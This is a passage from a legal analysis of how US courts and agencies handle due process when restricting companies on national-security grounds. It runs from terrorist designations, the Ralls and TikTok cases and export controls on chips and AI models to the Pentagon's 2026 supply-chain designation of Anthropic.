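That solution dates from *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), decided by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal agencies. In 1999 the Secretary of State had renewed the terrorist designation of the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group, and added the National Council as an alias for it. The designation froze the groups' money in American banks, barred certain members from entering the country, and made it a crime for anyone under American jurisdiction to knowingly give them material support.

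The statute gave the groups no say in the designation. The Secretary compiled a file and made findings from it without telling either group what it contained. The file could include press reports, hearsay, material from the internet, and classified documents that the government could show to the judges alone. The groups had 30 days to ask the court to review the designation, but the review was based on the same file, which they had never had a chance to answer.

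The groups first had to show that they had constitutional rights. In an earlier case about the People's Mojahedin, the D.C. Circuit (1999) had held that a foreign organisation without property or presence in the United States has no constitutional rights. By 1999 the National Council had an office in the National Press Building in Washington and claimed an interest in a small bank account. The court held that these connections were enough, although the government argued that they were too slight. An American company meets the condition because it has property or presence in the United States.

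The court then held that the Secretary had violated due process. It said she should have told the groups that a designation was coming, shown them the unclassified evidence and let them respond. She could notify them after the designation only if she showed the court that earlier notice would harm security or foreign policy. She could keep the classified material secret.

The court read the whole file, including the classified part, and upheld the designations under the statute. It asked only whether the Secretary had enough information "on the face of things". It then sent the case back to the Secretary without cancelling the designations, so the groups stayed on the list. The D.C. Circuit (2003) rejected another challenge by the People's Mojahedin and found that the Secretary had by then fully complied with the Constitution.

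In 2010 the group won again before the D.C. Circuit. The State Department had refused to remove it from the list and had shown it the unclassified evidence only after its decision was final. In 2012 the court gave the Secretary four months to reconsider, and she removed the group shortly before the deadline, more than eleven years after its first procedural victory. The procedural rulings may have helped, but the group was also lobbying heavily in Washington, and the court never found that it wasn't a terrorist organisation.

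### Ralls and the wind farms

In 2014 the same court extended these protections from terrorist designations to an ordinary commercial dispute. *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS* (Wakeman, 2014) described the decision as the first time a federal court had considered how due process applies to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). CFIUS is a group of government departments that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for security risks.

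Ralls was an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, both executives at the Chinese manufacturer Sany. In March 2012 it bought four small companies that held the rights to build wind farms in Oregon, where it planned to use Sany's turbines. The sites were in and around restricted airspace that the Navy used for training and bombing practice. At the Navy's request, Ralls moved the one site inside the airspace, but the new location was still inside it.

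According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014), Ralls sent CFIUS a 25-page notice on 28 June 2012 explaining why it thought the purchase was harmless, then answered questions and gave officials a presentation. On 25 July CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop construction and stay off the sites, and on 2 August it restricted Ralls's right to sell them. Neither order named the threat or disclosed any evidence. On 28 September President Obama ordered Ralls to give up the companies within 90 days. He cited "credible evidence" that Ralls might act against national security, which repeated the wording of the statute and gave Ralls almost no information.

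Ralls made an argument much like the comparison test for AI models. It alleged that dozens or even hundreds of foreign-made, foreign-owned turbines already stood in or near another part of the same airspace. The government conceded in court that other foreign-owned turbines were nearby. It may have had a good reason to treat Ralls differently, perhaps because of these particular owners or locations, but Ralls couldn't respond to that reason without knowing what it was.

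The government argued that no court could hear the case because the statute exempts the president's actions and findings from judicial review. The D.C. Circuit disagreed, saying that Congress must be much more explicit before a court will conclude that it meant to exclude constitutional claims. The court said judges could not second-guess the president's view that the purchase threatened security. But Ralls was asking only to see the evidence and respond to it before the president decided, and courts can rule on whether the Constitution requires that.

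The trial judge had held that Ralls had no protected property interest because it bought the companies knowing that the president might block the deal. The appeals court disagreed. Ralls owned the companies and their contracts outright under Oregon law, and the government couldn't weaken those rights by announcing in advance that it might take them away. The judges contrasted this with *Dames & Moore v. Regan*, a 1981 Supreme Court case about a company whose claim on Iranian assets depended on a federal licence that the government could revoke at any time. A business that depends on a revocable federal licence may therefore have a weaker claim than one that owns what it is losing.

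That left the question of what procedure Ralls should have had. The court held that due process required the government, at a minimum, to:

- inform Ralls of the official action;
- give it access to the unclassified evidence behind the action;
- give it an opportunity to rebut that evidence.

Ralls should have had all of this before the president banned the purchase. The government pointed to the notice, the questions and the presentation, but the court found them inadequate because Ralls had never had the chance "to tailor its submission" to the government's concerns. Without knowing those concerns, Ralls could only tell CFIUS in general terms that its wind farms were safe, and couldn't correct any specific mistake.

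The court found a clear violation even though it wasn't sure that more procedure would have changed the president's mind. It did not require the government to disclose classified material, and it left the trial judge to decide whether executive privilege, which protects some confidential government deliberations, covered any of the rest. Ralls had also argued that the president exceeded his statutory powers, but the trial judge held that the statute barred this claim, and Ralls did not appeal that ruling.

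The D.C. Circuit also let Ralls continue its challenge to the amended CFIUS order, which had lasted only 57 days before the president replaced it. Courts normally dismiss a challenge to an order that has ended, but they make an exception if the action was too brief to litigate fully and the challenger shows a reasonable expectation that the government will do the same thing to it again. The court said that agency actions usually meet the first condition if they typically last less than two years. Withdrawing an order therefore doesn't automatically end a lawsuit.

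When the case returned to the trial court, the judge ordered CFIUS to disclose the unclassified information and findings behind its recommendation. Ralls could then rebut them in writing before CFIUS sent the president an updated recommendation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*. CFIUS handed over 3,487 pages on 21 November 2014, according to Mayer Brown's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review* (2014). The government had previously explained its decision in a sentence, and it had clearly withheld at least some of this material for reasons other than secrecy.

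Ralls had won on procedure, but the parties settled before anyone learned whether a proper rebuttal of the government's evidence would have worked. Martin (2015), in *CFIUS*, reported that the government had agreed to let Ralls sell the development rights to an investor. Steptoe's *Ralls and US Government Settle Only CFIUS Suit in History* pointed out that the settlement also avoided a ruling on whether CFIUS had authority to issue such orders without the president.

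### Summaries of secret evidence

*Ralls* doesn't help much when all the important evidence is classified. In 2012, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, went further in *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury*. The Treasury had frozen the assets of an Oregon charity in February 2004 and designated it a supporter of terrorism that September. The department had three reasons but gave the charity timely notice of only one.

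The court held that the Treasury should have given the charity a proper statement of reasons. The Treasury should also have tried to reduce the unfairness of using classified evidence, either by writing an unclassified summary or by letting a lawyer with a security clearance read the documents. The judges recognised that some evidence is too sensitive even to summarise, so they required the government to consider these measures in each case but not always to adopt them. The D.C. Circuit accepted a similar approach in *Fares v. Smith* (2018), finding that unclassified summaries had given alleged money launderers in Panama adequate notice.

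The value of a summary depends on how specific it is. "The model presents a serious cyber risk" only restates the conclusion. "In May, in three of five attempts, a tester got the model to write working attack code for flaws that were not yet public" gives the developer something to check without identifying the tester or the flaws. The developer could try to reproduce the result, run the same test on other models, or show that the flaws were already public.

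The charity still lost on its designation. The Ninth Circuit reviewed the full record, including the classified evidence, and found the error harmless because better procedure would not have changed the result. This is hard to reconcile with *Ralls*, where the D.C. Circuit refused to excuse the violation even though it was unsure that more procedure would have mattered. The D.C. Circuit's approach is more convincing, because a judge who has read only the government's secret evidence cannot easily guess how the other side would have answered it. But the Ninth Circuit's approach is attractive in practice, since few judges want to unfreeze money they believe is going to terrorists because the government's letter was inadequate.

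### How closely judges look at thin evidence

Judges can be much tougher on the government when a statute lets them review the evidence under ordinary administrative law. On 14 January 2021, in the last week of the first Trump administration, the Pentagon listed the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi as a "Communist Chinese military company". Under an executive order, the listing would soon have barred Americans from buying Xiaomi's shares.

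The Pentagon gave two main reasons for listing Xiaomi. The company was investing heavily in 5G and artificial intelligence, which have military uses, and a Chinese government ministry had given its founder, Lei Jun, an award for building "socialism with Chinese characteristics". In March, federal judge Rudolph Contreras blocked the listing while the case continued. He interpreted the statute's requirement of affiliation to mean effective control by the Chinese military or government, and found that neither the investments nor the award showed such control. He noted that 5G and AI were becoming standard in consumer electronics and that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the award. He also doubted that serious national-security interests were at stake, since the Pentagon had not used its listing power for almost twenty years.

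In May Contreras blocked the listing of Luokung, a Chinese mapping company, for similar reasons. The Pentagon then agreed to drop Xiaomi from the list. Both companies won under the APA, so he didn't have to decide how much notice the Constitution required. Xiaomi got its injunction eight weeks after the listing, while Ralls needed almost two years to win its constitutional claim.

Companies did worse in 2025. In July another judge of the same court, Paul Friedman, upheld the Pentagon's listing of Hesai, a Chinese maker of lidar, the laser sensors that help self-driving cars detect their surroundings. In September he upheld the listing of DJI, the world's largest drone maker. Both companies appealed.

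A more deferential judge only partly explains the difference. In 2021, Congress had replaced the old listing law with a broader one that also covers companies contributing to the Chinese defence industry through "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between its civilian and military sectors. Under the new law, the Pentagon doesn't have to show that the military controls a company. The Pentagon had also compiled a fuller record on Hesai, after removing the company from the list in October 2024 and immediately relisting it with a new explanation.

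Friedman examined the evidence against DJI and rejected most of the Pentagon's arguments. He upheld the listing mainly because the Chinese government had recognised DJI as a national technology centre, a status that brings financial benefits, and because its drones had substantial military uses. DJI argued that it prohibits customers from using its drones in combat, but Friedman considered this irrelevant because armies could use the drones, and had used them, regardless of the company's policy.

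If a court applied his reasoning to an AI model, a developer's safeguards might be irrelevant under a statute that covers only what the underlying technology can do. But a filter that stops most misuse is a much stronger safeguard than a ban in the terms of sale, and a court would have to consider the filter under a statute concerned with the risk from actual users. Contreras and Friedman had to apply whatever test Congress wrote, so a restriction with weak evidence under a narrow statute can be upheld under a broad one. In 2026 Anthropic challenged its own designation by the Pentagon in court.

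### TikTok and predictions of harm

In *TikTok v. Garland*, decided in January 2025, the Supreme Court considered a law requiring TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app's American business or see the app banned. The government feared that China could force ByteDance to hand over data on the app's about 170 million American users and then use it for spying or blackmail, though this had mostly not happened yet.

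TikTok objected that this was speculation, but the Court unanimously upheld the law. It assumed that the law affected free speech and required it to serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. But it gave substantial weight to the government's predictions, reasoning that officials dealing with foreign threats often have to act on inference before they have complete evidence. TikTok also complained that other apps collect similar data. The Court replied that Congress could deal with part of a problem at a time, which was much the same as what Judge Corcoran had said about phenformin.

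The inference was reasonable because the amount of data TikTok collected was well documented and Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. The Court had to accept a prediction about what China would do with access to the data, but not an untested claim about what the app could do. A claim about an AI model's capabilities involves both kinds of uncertainty, and deference makes less sense for the technical part because someone could test it.

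The Court also deferred to Congress, which had held hearings and passed a public law. TikTok had been negotiating with the government for years, and the law gave ByteDance 270 days to find a buyer. An official who sends a letter at short notice can cite the same case, but it gives much weaker support to a restriction imposed without that process.

The government submitted classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see, but the Court stated that it based its decision entirely on the public record. In a separate opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this and warned that secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns. The Court didn't forbid the use of secret evidence, so lower courts can still read classified files privately where the law allows. The case shows that the government can sometimes win a major national-security case on public evidence alone.

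The same statute has a more careful procedure for other apps. Before the president can add another company under its general rule, he must publish a notice of the proposed decision and, at least 30 days in advance, give Congress a public report describing the specific security concern, with any secret details in a classified annex. Congress evidently thought a government could explain a threat from commercial software without revealing its sources.

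### One substantiated reason

European judges hold the evidence to a higher standard. In 2001, the United Nations put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of suspected terrorist supporters, and the European Union froze his assets as a result. The EU's highest court annulled the freeze in 2008 because nobody had told him why he was on the list. The European Commission then sent him a short summary of the UN's reasons, considered his reply and kept the freeze in place.

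In *Commission v Kadi*, in July 2013, the court ruled for Kadi again, holding that EU judges must check whether at least one of the stated reasons is specific, supported by evidence and enough on its own to justify the measure. The burden of proof is on the authorities. If some evidence is too sensitive to show the person affected, the judges can examine it themselves and decide whether that person should get a summary. If the authorities won't show it even to the judges, the court decides without it.

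The allegation that firms Kadi owned in Albania had channelled money to extremists failed because the UN's summary didn't identify the firms, the extremists or the dates. Other allegations were specific enough for him to answer, and he did so in detail, but the EU authorities had no evidence to rebut his replies. They had relied on the summary and never obtained the material behind it.

This standard isn't especially high. One good reason is enough even if the others are baseless, and DJI's listing would probably have survived. But the standard would stop a government from acting on someone else's conclusion without checking it. That is a real risk with AI models, since a report may come from a rival company or a foreign agency, and officials may lack the expertise to reproduce its findings.

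*Kadi* may make intelligence agencies reluctant to share information with governments whose judges might insist on seeing it. Some justified measures will also fail because nobody will reveal the source behind them. American judges largely avoid these problems by declining to review the threat assessment at all, which protects sources but also means that courts don't catch mistakes in the assessment.

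### What a company can count on

When the government restricts an American company's property on security grounds, the company has a strong claim to know what the government has done, see the unclassified evidence and answer it. Under *Ralls*, the company can bring that claim even where Congress has barred most judicial review. But *Ralls* is a decision of one appeals court, and the Supreme Court has never adopted its rule, so another circuit could disagree.

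The rulings are less clear about when the government must give notice and a hearing. *Ralls* requires disclosure before the decision, but *Ewing* lets the government act first in some emergencies. The terrorist-list cases let officials delay notice if they can justify the delay to a court. *Barchi* suggests that even in a real emergency, the hearing must come soon enough to be useful.

The government also decides what to classify. Officials can reduce what they have to disclose by classifying more of the file, and judges seldom overrule them. Whether the company gets a summary depends partly on where it sues and partly on how sensitive the evidence is. Even with a good summary and a full hearing, the company may be addressing an official who has already decided. American courts also will not normally replace the official's judgment that a threat exists with their own.

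The remedy is uncertain too. A company that proves a violation may get only a new procedure while the restriction stays in force, as the National Council did in 2001. A company can get an injunction much sooner, but Xiaomi's depended on the APA, most of which doesn't apply to export controls.

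## Export controls from the 1990s to early 2026: listed thresholds and private letters

Since most of the APA doesn't apply to export controls, a company's protection depends largely on how the government writes the controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports of civilian technology, has two main methods. It publishes a list of items, many of them defined by something measurable, so a company can check its product before selling it. It also controls exports based on who will use them and for what, and can do so by sending one company a private letter, without publishing any threshold. Both methods are part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS now issues under ECRA.

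### Encryption and free speech

In the 1990s the government restricted exports of encryption software by key length. A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of guessing it. For much of the decade, American companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about 1.1 trillion values. In January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours using a network of university computers. By then the government was starting to allow 56-bit keys, which have 65,536 times as many possible values. In July 1998 a purpose-built machine broke one in 56 hours. In January 2000 the Commerce Department largely stopped limiting key length for ordinary commercial products, although it still reviewed many of them before export.

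Anyone could apply this threshold, but it went out of date within a few years, and it did not stop foreign programmers from writing strong encryption themselves.

The encryption rules also led to the first major court challenges that treated software controls as limits on speech. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department, which then ran the controls, whether he could publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed an arms export licence. He sued, and in May 1999 the Ninth Circuit ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that source code, the form of a program that people read and write, can be protected speech. It also held that the licensing system was a prior restraint, meaning that people needed official permission before they spoke, and that it was unconstitutional because officials had almost unlimited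 discretion and faced no firm deadline or effective court review.

The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules and the rehearing never took place. The Sixth Circuit's April 2000 decision in *Junger v. Daley* was more lasting. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. Officials let him export a printed chapter containing code but required a licence for the electronic version. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It did not strike down the controls, and it accepted that national security could sometimes outweigh the interest in free speech. BIS kept the distinction between printed and electronic code in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016).

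Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish code, which gave them a stronger speech claim than a company has when it sells access to a program and keeps the code secret. The Ninth Circuit's objections about deadlines and judicial review are more widely useful, because they concern how officials run a licensing system and would apply wherever a court decides the licensed activity is speech.

### AI chips and model weights

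In October 2022 BIS used a published threshold to restrict exports of AI chips to China. The aim, according to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past*, was to keep Chinese firms from getting the chips they needed to train and run AI models. BIS scored each chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it was working on. Nvidia's A100 could perform 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the threshold of 4,800. The rule covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers a version of the A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second.

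A year later BIS dropped the data-speed condition and added a measure of performance relative to chip size, along with some lower thresholds. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under one of the new thresholds of 2,400. Companies can nearly always design a product to fall just below a published number. BIS can revise the number, but its revisions will usually lag behind the companies' designs.

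The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 applied the same method to AI models. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, it imposed the first export restrictions on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The rule covered models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. A common estimate of a model's training operations is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. A model with one trillion weights, all active, trained on 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the rule would cover it.

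Companies could not export covered weights to arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia. In most other countries, only companies based in the United States or one of 18 close allies could store them, and only in data centres that met strict security standards. BIS exempted models whose weights anyone could download, and closed models less powerful than the best of those.

Computing power is a poor measure of danger. Better training methods can produce a more capable model from fewer operations, and the number of operations doesn't measure how well the safeguards work. But a developer can calculate that number in advance, and officials can't easily lower the threshold for one company they dislike.

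BIS abandoned the rule before companies had to comply with most of it. In May 2025 the agency called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and said it would rescind it. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded that month, but Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) refers only to a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, by June 2026 BIS was not enforcing any numerical threshold for exporting an AI model.

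### Licences required by letter

The other kind of control covers even items with ordinary specifications. An American company needs a licence to sell an office printer if it knows that the buyer is Russian military intelligence. "Knowledge" here includes being aware that something is highly probable. But a seller may still not know who its customers really are, while the government has intelligence about them.

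In an is-informed letter, BIS tells a company that it now needs a licence for specified exports because they might reach a prohibited use or user. Competitors selling the same thing are unaffected unless they get letters too. BIS can send a letter in days, whereas a new regulation often takes months. A letter also lets BIS avoid publishing its concerns, which could warn a smuggler or expose a source. Under some of its end-use rules, officials can inform a company orally if they confirm it in writing within two working days.

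On 26 August 2022 the government informed Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence, effective immediately, to sell the A100 and its forthcoming successor, the H100, to China or Russia. The stated reason was that the Chinese or Russian military might use the chips. Nvidia told investors that about $400 million of expected Chinese sales that quarter were at risk. Its rival AMD received a similar requirement. The letters served as a stopgap until BIS published the October rule six weeks later, which set thresholds for the whole industry and invited comments.

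The next major chip letter came on 9 April 2025, when the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with the threshold published in the 2023 rule. Five days later the government said the requirement would last indefinitely. Its stated reason was that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips and supplies it could no longer use, and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth of H20s that quarter.

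In mid-July Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of licences, and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked the reversal to a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In August President Trump said Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales, though sharing revenue does nothing to keep the chips out of supercomputers.

In late May 2025, BIS also sent letters to the main suppliers of chip-design software, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, requiring them to get licences to sell much of it to customers in China. BIS again cited the risk of military use. China provided about 16% of Synopsys's annual revenue and 12% of Cadence's, and Synopsys withdrew its financial forecasts. BIS lifted the restrictions on 2 July, less than six weeks after the first letter, as part of a trade truce with China. In September, Synopsys partly blamed the restrictions for disappointing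 results, saying they had disrupted new chip designs in China.

Both 2025 restrictions eased because of trade negotiations, and the government did not publicly explain why the military risk had fallen. The risk may still have been real, since a government can believe a sale is dangerous and allow it anyway to get something it wants more. But the companies could not have ended either restriction by improving a product or its safeguards, and outsiders could not check whether the stated reason still applied.

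The letters to Nvidia and the software companies concerned sales to particular countries or their military users, and did not require licences for customers worldwide.

### Military intelligence and emerging technology

Two provisions became especially important in June 2026, because the Commerce Department cited them as its authority for the June order.

One is section 744.22 of the EAR, which contains the military-intelligence controls BIS created in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). BIS posts the current text as *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. Companies need a licence for any item subject to the EAR if they know it is intended for a military-intelligence use or user in Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a small group of embargoed countries. Military-intelligence users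 are the intelligence and reconnaissance organisations of those countries' armed forces, such as Russia's GRU, including their offices abroad.

"Military-intelligence end use" means work such as developing, producing, operating or repairing listed military items to support one of those organisations. This narrow definition would not clearly cover foreign spies who used a commercial program to plan a hack, but the controls would still cover selling them the program because of who they are.

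BIS can also inform an individual company that it needs a licence because there is an "unacceptable risk" that its exports will reach such a use or user. The regulation doesn't define "unacceptable" or specify how much evidence BIS needs. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial. It proposed revising these controls in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), but the version of the regulation it posted in February 2025 didn't include those changes.

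The other provision is section 4817 of the U.S. Code, part of ECRA, which deals with emerging technologies. It requires the president to set up a continuing process, involving several departments, to identify technologies that are essential to national security. Officials must draw on both public and classified information. They must also consider:

- how far the technology has developed in other countries;
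- how controls might affect its development in the United States;
- whether controls would effectively limit its spread abroad.

The process must include a period for public notice and comment. The first and third considerations address much the same question as a comparison test.

The Commerce Department then controls the technologies identified this way. It can publish regulations or use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress approved something very like an is-informed letter, but for technology "identified pursuant to" the process with public comment. Lawyers can disagree about whether an interim letter may come before that process is finished. It would be odd to require officials to finish first, because an interim control is most useful while they are still deciding. But if they can skip the process altogether, the list of considerations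 barely constrains them.

Section 4817 also requires the department, when it sets the level of control, to consider which countries already face export restrictions and how people might use the technology. The department can't use this power over certain informational materials, such as books and films. It may require licences for finished products that a company generally sells to its customers, but it doesn't have to.

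Officials were slow to use section 4817. A congressional advisory commission criticised the Commerce Department for twice asking the public what counted as emerging or foundational technology and then taking no further action, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies Still Not in Place*. BIS later used section 4817 to control some items, including, in August 2022, software for designing the most advanced chips.

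BIS's public list also has a temporary category, 0Y521, for items the agency wants to control before it has worked out a permanent entry. In January 2020 BIS used it for software that trains neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. The control took effect immediately, but BIS published a technical description of the software and asked for comments. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could do the same for AI models once it had settled on technical parameters. The government can therefore act quickly on emerging technology and still publish what it is restricting, unless the description itself would reveal a secret.

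### The exemption from ordinary procedure

ECRA exempts actions taken under it from most of the APA, with an exception for civil penalties (50 U.S.C. § 4821). BIS must therefore offer a company a formal hearing before fining it for violating an export control, but not before imposing the control. A company could lose billions of dollars in sales because of a control without getting a hearing, yet be entitled to one over a much smaller fine.

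The export-control statute that preceded the 2018 law, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, had almost the same exemption. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedure, explained that licensing decisions under the old statute were final and that courts could not review them or the department's rules. But Congress also said in that statute that, where practicable, it wanted officials to propose new export regulations and take public comments before the regulations took effect.

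Section 4821 has no such statement. It requires the president to give two congressional committees advance notice of proposed changes to the EAR, with reasons. An is-informed letter applies the existing regulations to one company without changing them, so this requirement probably doesn't cover it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, ECRA is permanent, unlike earlier export-control statutes. Congress therefore has no regular occasion to reconsider the exemption.

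There are reasonable arguments for the exemption. Export controls affect foreign policy, and a company that could contest every licence requirement in court might ship its goods before the case ended. These arguments are strongest when BIS stops a particular shipment to a particular buyer, and weaker when it restricts a product that millions of people already use.

### What counts as an export

BIS can require an export licence only for an export or one of the related transfers abroad that it also controls. Its regulation *Export* defines the term to include sending an item out of the United States in any manner and releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. BIS calls such a release a deemed export and treats it as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. The definition of a deemed export excludes object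 code, the version of a program that a computer runs.

Suppose a German engineer works for a chip company in Seattle on a temporary visa. Showing controlled source code to her is a deemed export to Germany. It stops being one if she becomes a permanent US resident, because the deemed export rules don't apply to permanent residents or naturalised citizens, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*.

Under the *Release* regulation, a release happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals controlled technology or source code, or when someone passes on such information in speech or writing. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology is not enough, as Harvard Law Review notes. If the engineer runs a finished program and never sees its code, the company hasn't released the source code to her. The program's output might still contain controlled technology, which ECRA defines as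 information necessary to develop, produce or use an item. In the EAR, BIS uses "required" instead of "necessary".

Under the regulation headed *Published*, software is generally outside the EAR once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. A company can publish software by posting it online or by selling subscriptions to anyone who wants one. When BIS adopted this wording in 2016, one commenter called internet posting a loophole, but BIS kept it. BIS made exceptions for some encryption software and later for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. A model whose weights anyone can download and share is therefore normally outside BIS's control, however dangerous it may be. Whether a paid AI service counts as published is less clear, because its customers can use the model but can't pass it on.

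BIS can change these definitions when they don't fit a technology. For encryption, it adopted *Export of encryption source code and object code software*, a special definition that includes downloading the software to places abroad or causing someone else to do so. Companies could read the new definition before deciding what to put online.

### Using software without receiving it

Cloud computing made the definition of an export harder to apply, because customers abroad could use software that stayed on an American server. BIS answered companies' questions in three advisory opinions, which DeButts (2014) summarised.

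In an opinion responding to a company's question, BIS (2009) said that renting out computing power over the internet was a service outside the EAR, since the provider wasn't sending the user any commodity, software or technology. The provider also didn't have to ask its customers' nationality. But sending controlled software or technical instructions to a customer would still be an export, and a provider would need a licence if it knew its service would directly help with certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work.

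The second opinion dates from January 2011, and BIS lists it in *Advisory Opinions* as "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports". It concerned foreign IT staff who worked for a cloud provider and might see customers' controlled data. BIS concluded that the provider didn't need deemed-export licences for these staff, because the customers who owned the data, rather than the provider, might be exporting it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cloud Computing* (2013) notes that BIS had issued formal guidance on cloud services when the other main export agencies had not.

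The 2014 question concerned a service closer to modern AI services, in which customers would use complete programs on a server without downloading them. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS said there was no export of software, because the customer only sent in data and got processed data back. It added that "there may be export of technology in this context". That possibility would rarely matter for an ordinary accounting program, but an AI model can produce technical information that the customer never supplied.

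The opinions are narrower than industry practice sometimes suggests, because they concerned the facts particular companies described. BIS warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. BIS also wrote all three opinions years before anyone sold access to a large language model. But businesses relied on them, and they were still on the BIS website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. A company reading them before the June order would have had good reason to think it could serve foreign users without an export licence.

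Some members of Congress wanted to give BIS clear power over remote access, mainly because Chinese companies could go to other countries to rent advanced chips they weren't allowed to buy. The House passed a bill to do this in 2024, but it never became law. The House passed another, the *Remote Access Security Act*, by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*.

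The bill would let BIS regulate a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network if the commerce secretary determined that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned regulations, including the risk they addressed and their likely effect on the economy, but the committees could not veto the regulations. The bill would leave section 4817 and the APA exemption unchanged, so it would expand BIS's authority without giving companies a hearing.

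The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill that Senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. In August 2026, Policy Soup's *H.R. 2683 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed the House bill as in committee.

BIS has since dealt with part of the problem through its existing end-use controls. In November 2026 it announced an interim rule in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that companies now need a licence to supply advanced chips for data centres that provide significant computing power to firms headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule took effect on 19 November without a comment period, but BIS published it, and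 it applies to every supplier. Because the rule controls where companies can send chips, BIS didn't have to treat a customer's remote use of a computer as an export.

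## February 2026 onward: the Pentagon's supply-chain designation of Anthropic

When the Commerce Department sent the June order, Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon in two courts. In March 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. A judge in California later struck down one version of the designation, and an appeals court in Washington upheld another on largely the same facts.

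### The quarrel over military use

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual, since Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce them.

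In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such weapons and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the same company either as a danger to national security or as essential.

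Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth posted that he was directing the designation, and that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The risk assessment came afterwards, in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. He dated it 2 March, the next working day, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

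### What the two statutes require

Hegseth used two procurement statutes. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, which Congress passed in 2010, lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive national-security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers information technology more broadly.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
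| Source of the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Written finding | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security | The same |
| Less intrusive measures | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available, and tell Congress which ones he considered | The secretary must find that none is reasonably available |
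| Notice to the company | The statute requires none in advance | Notice and 30 days to respond, though the agency can act first if the need is urgent |
| Court review | Ordinary lawsuit | Petition to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days |

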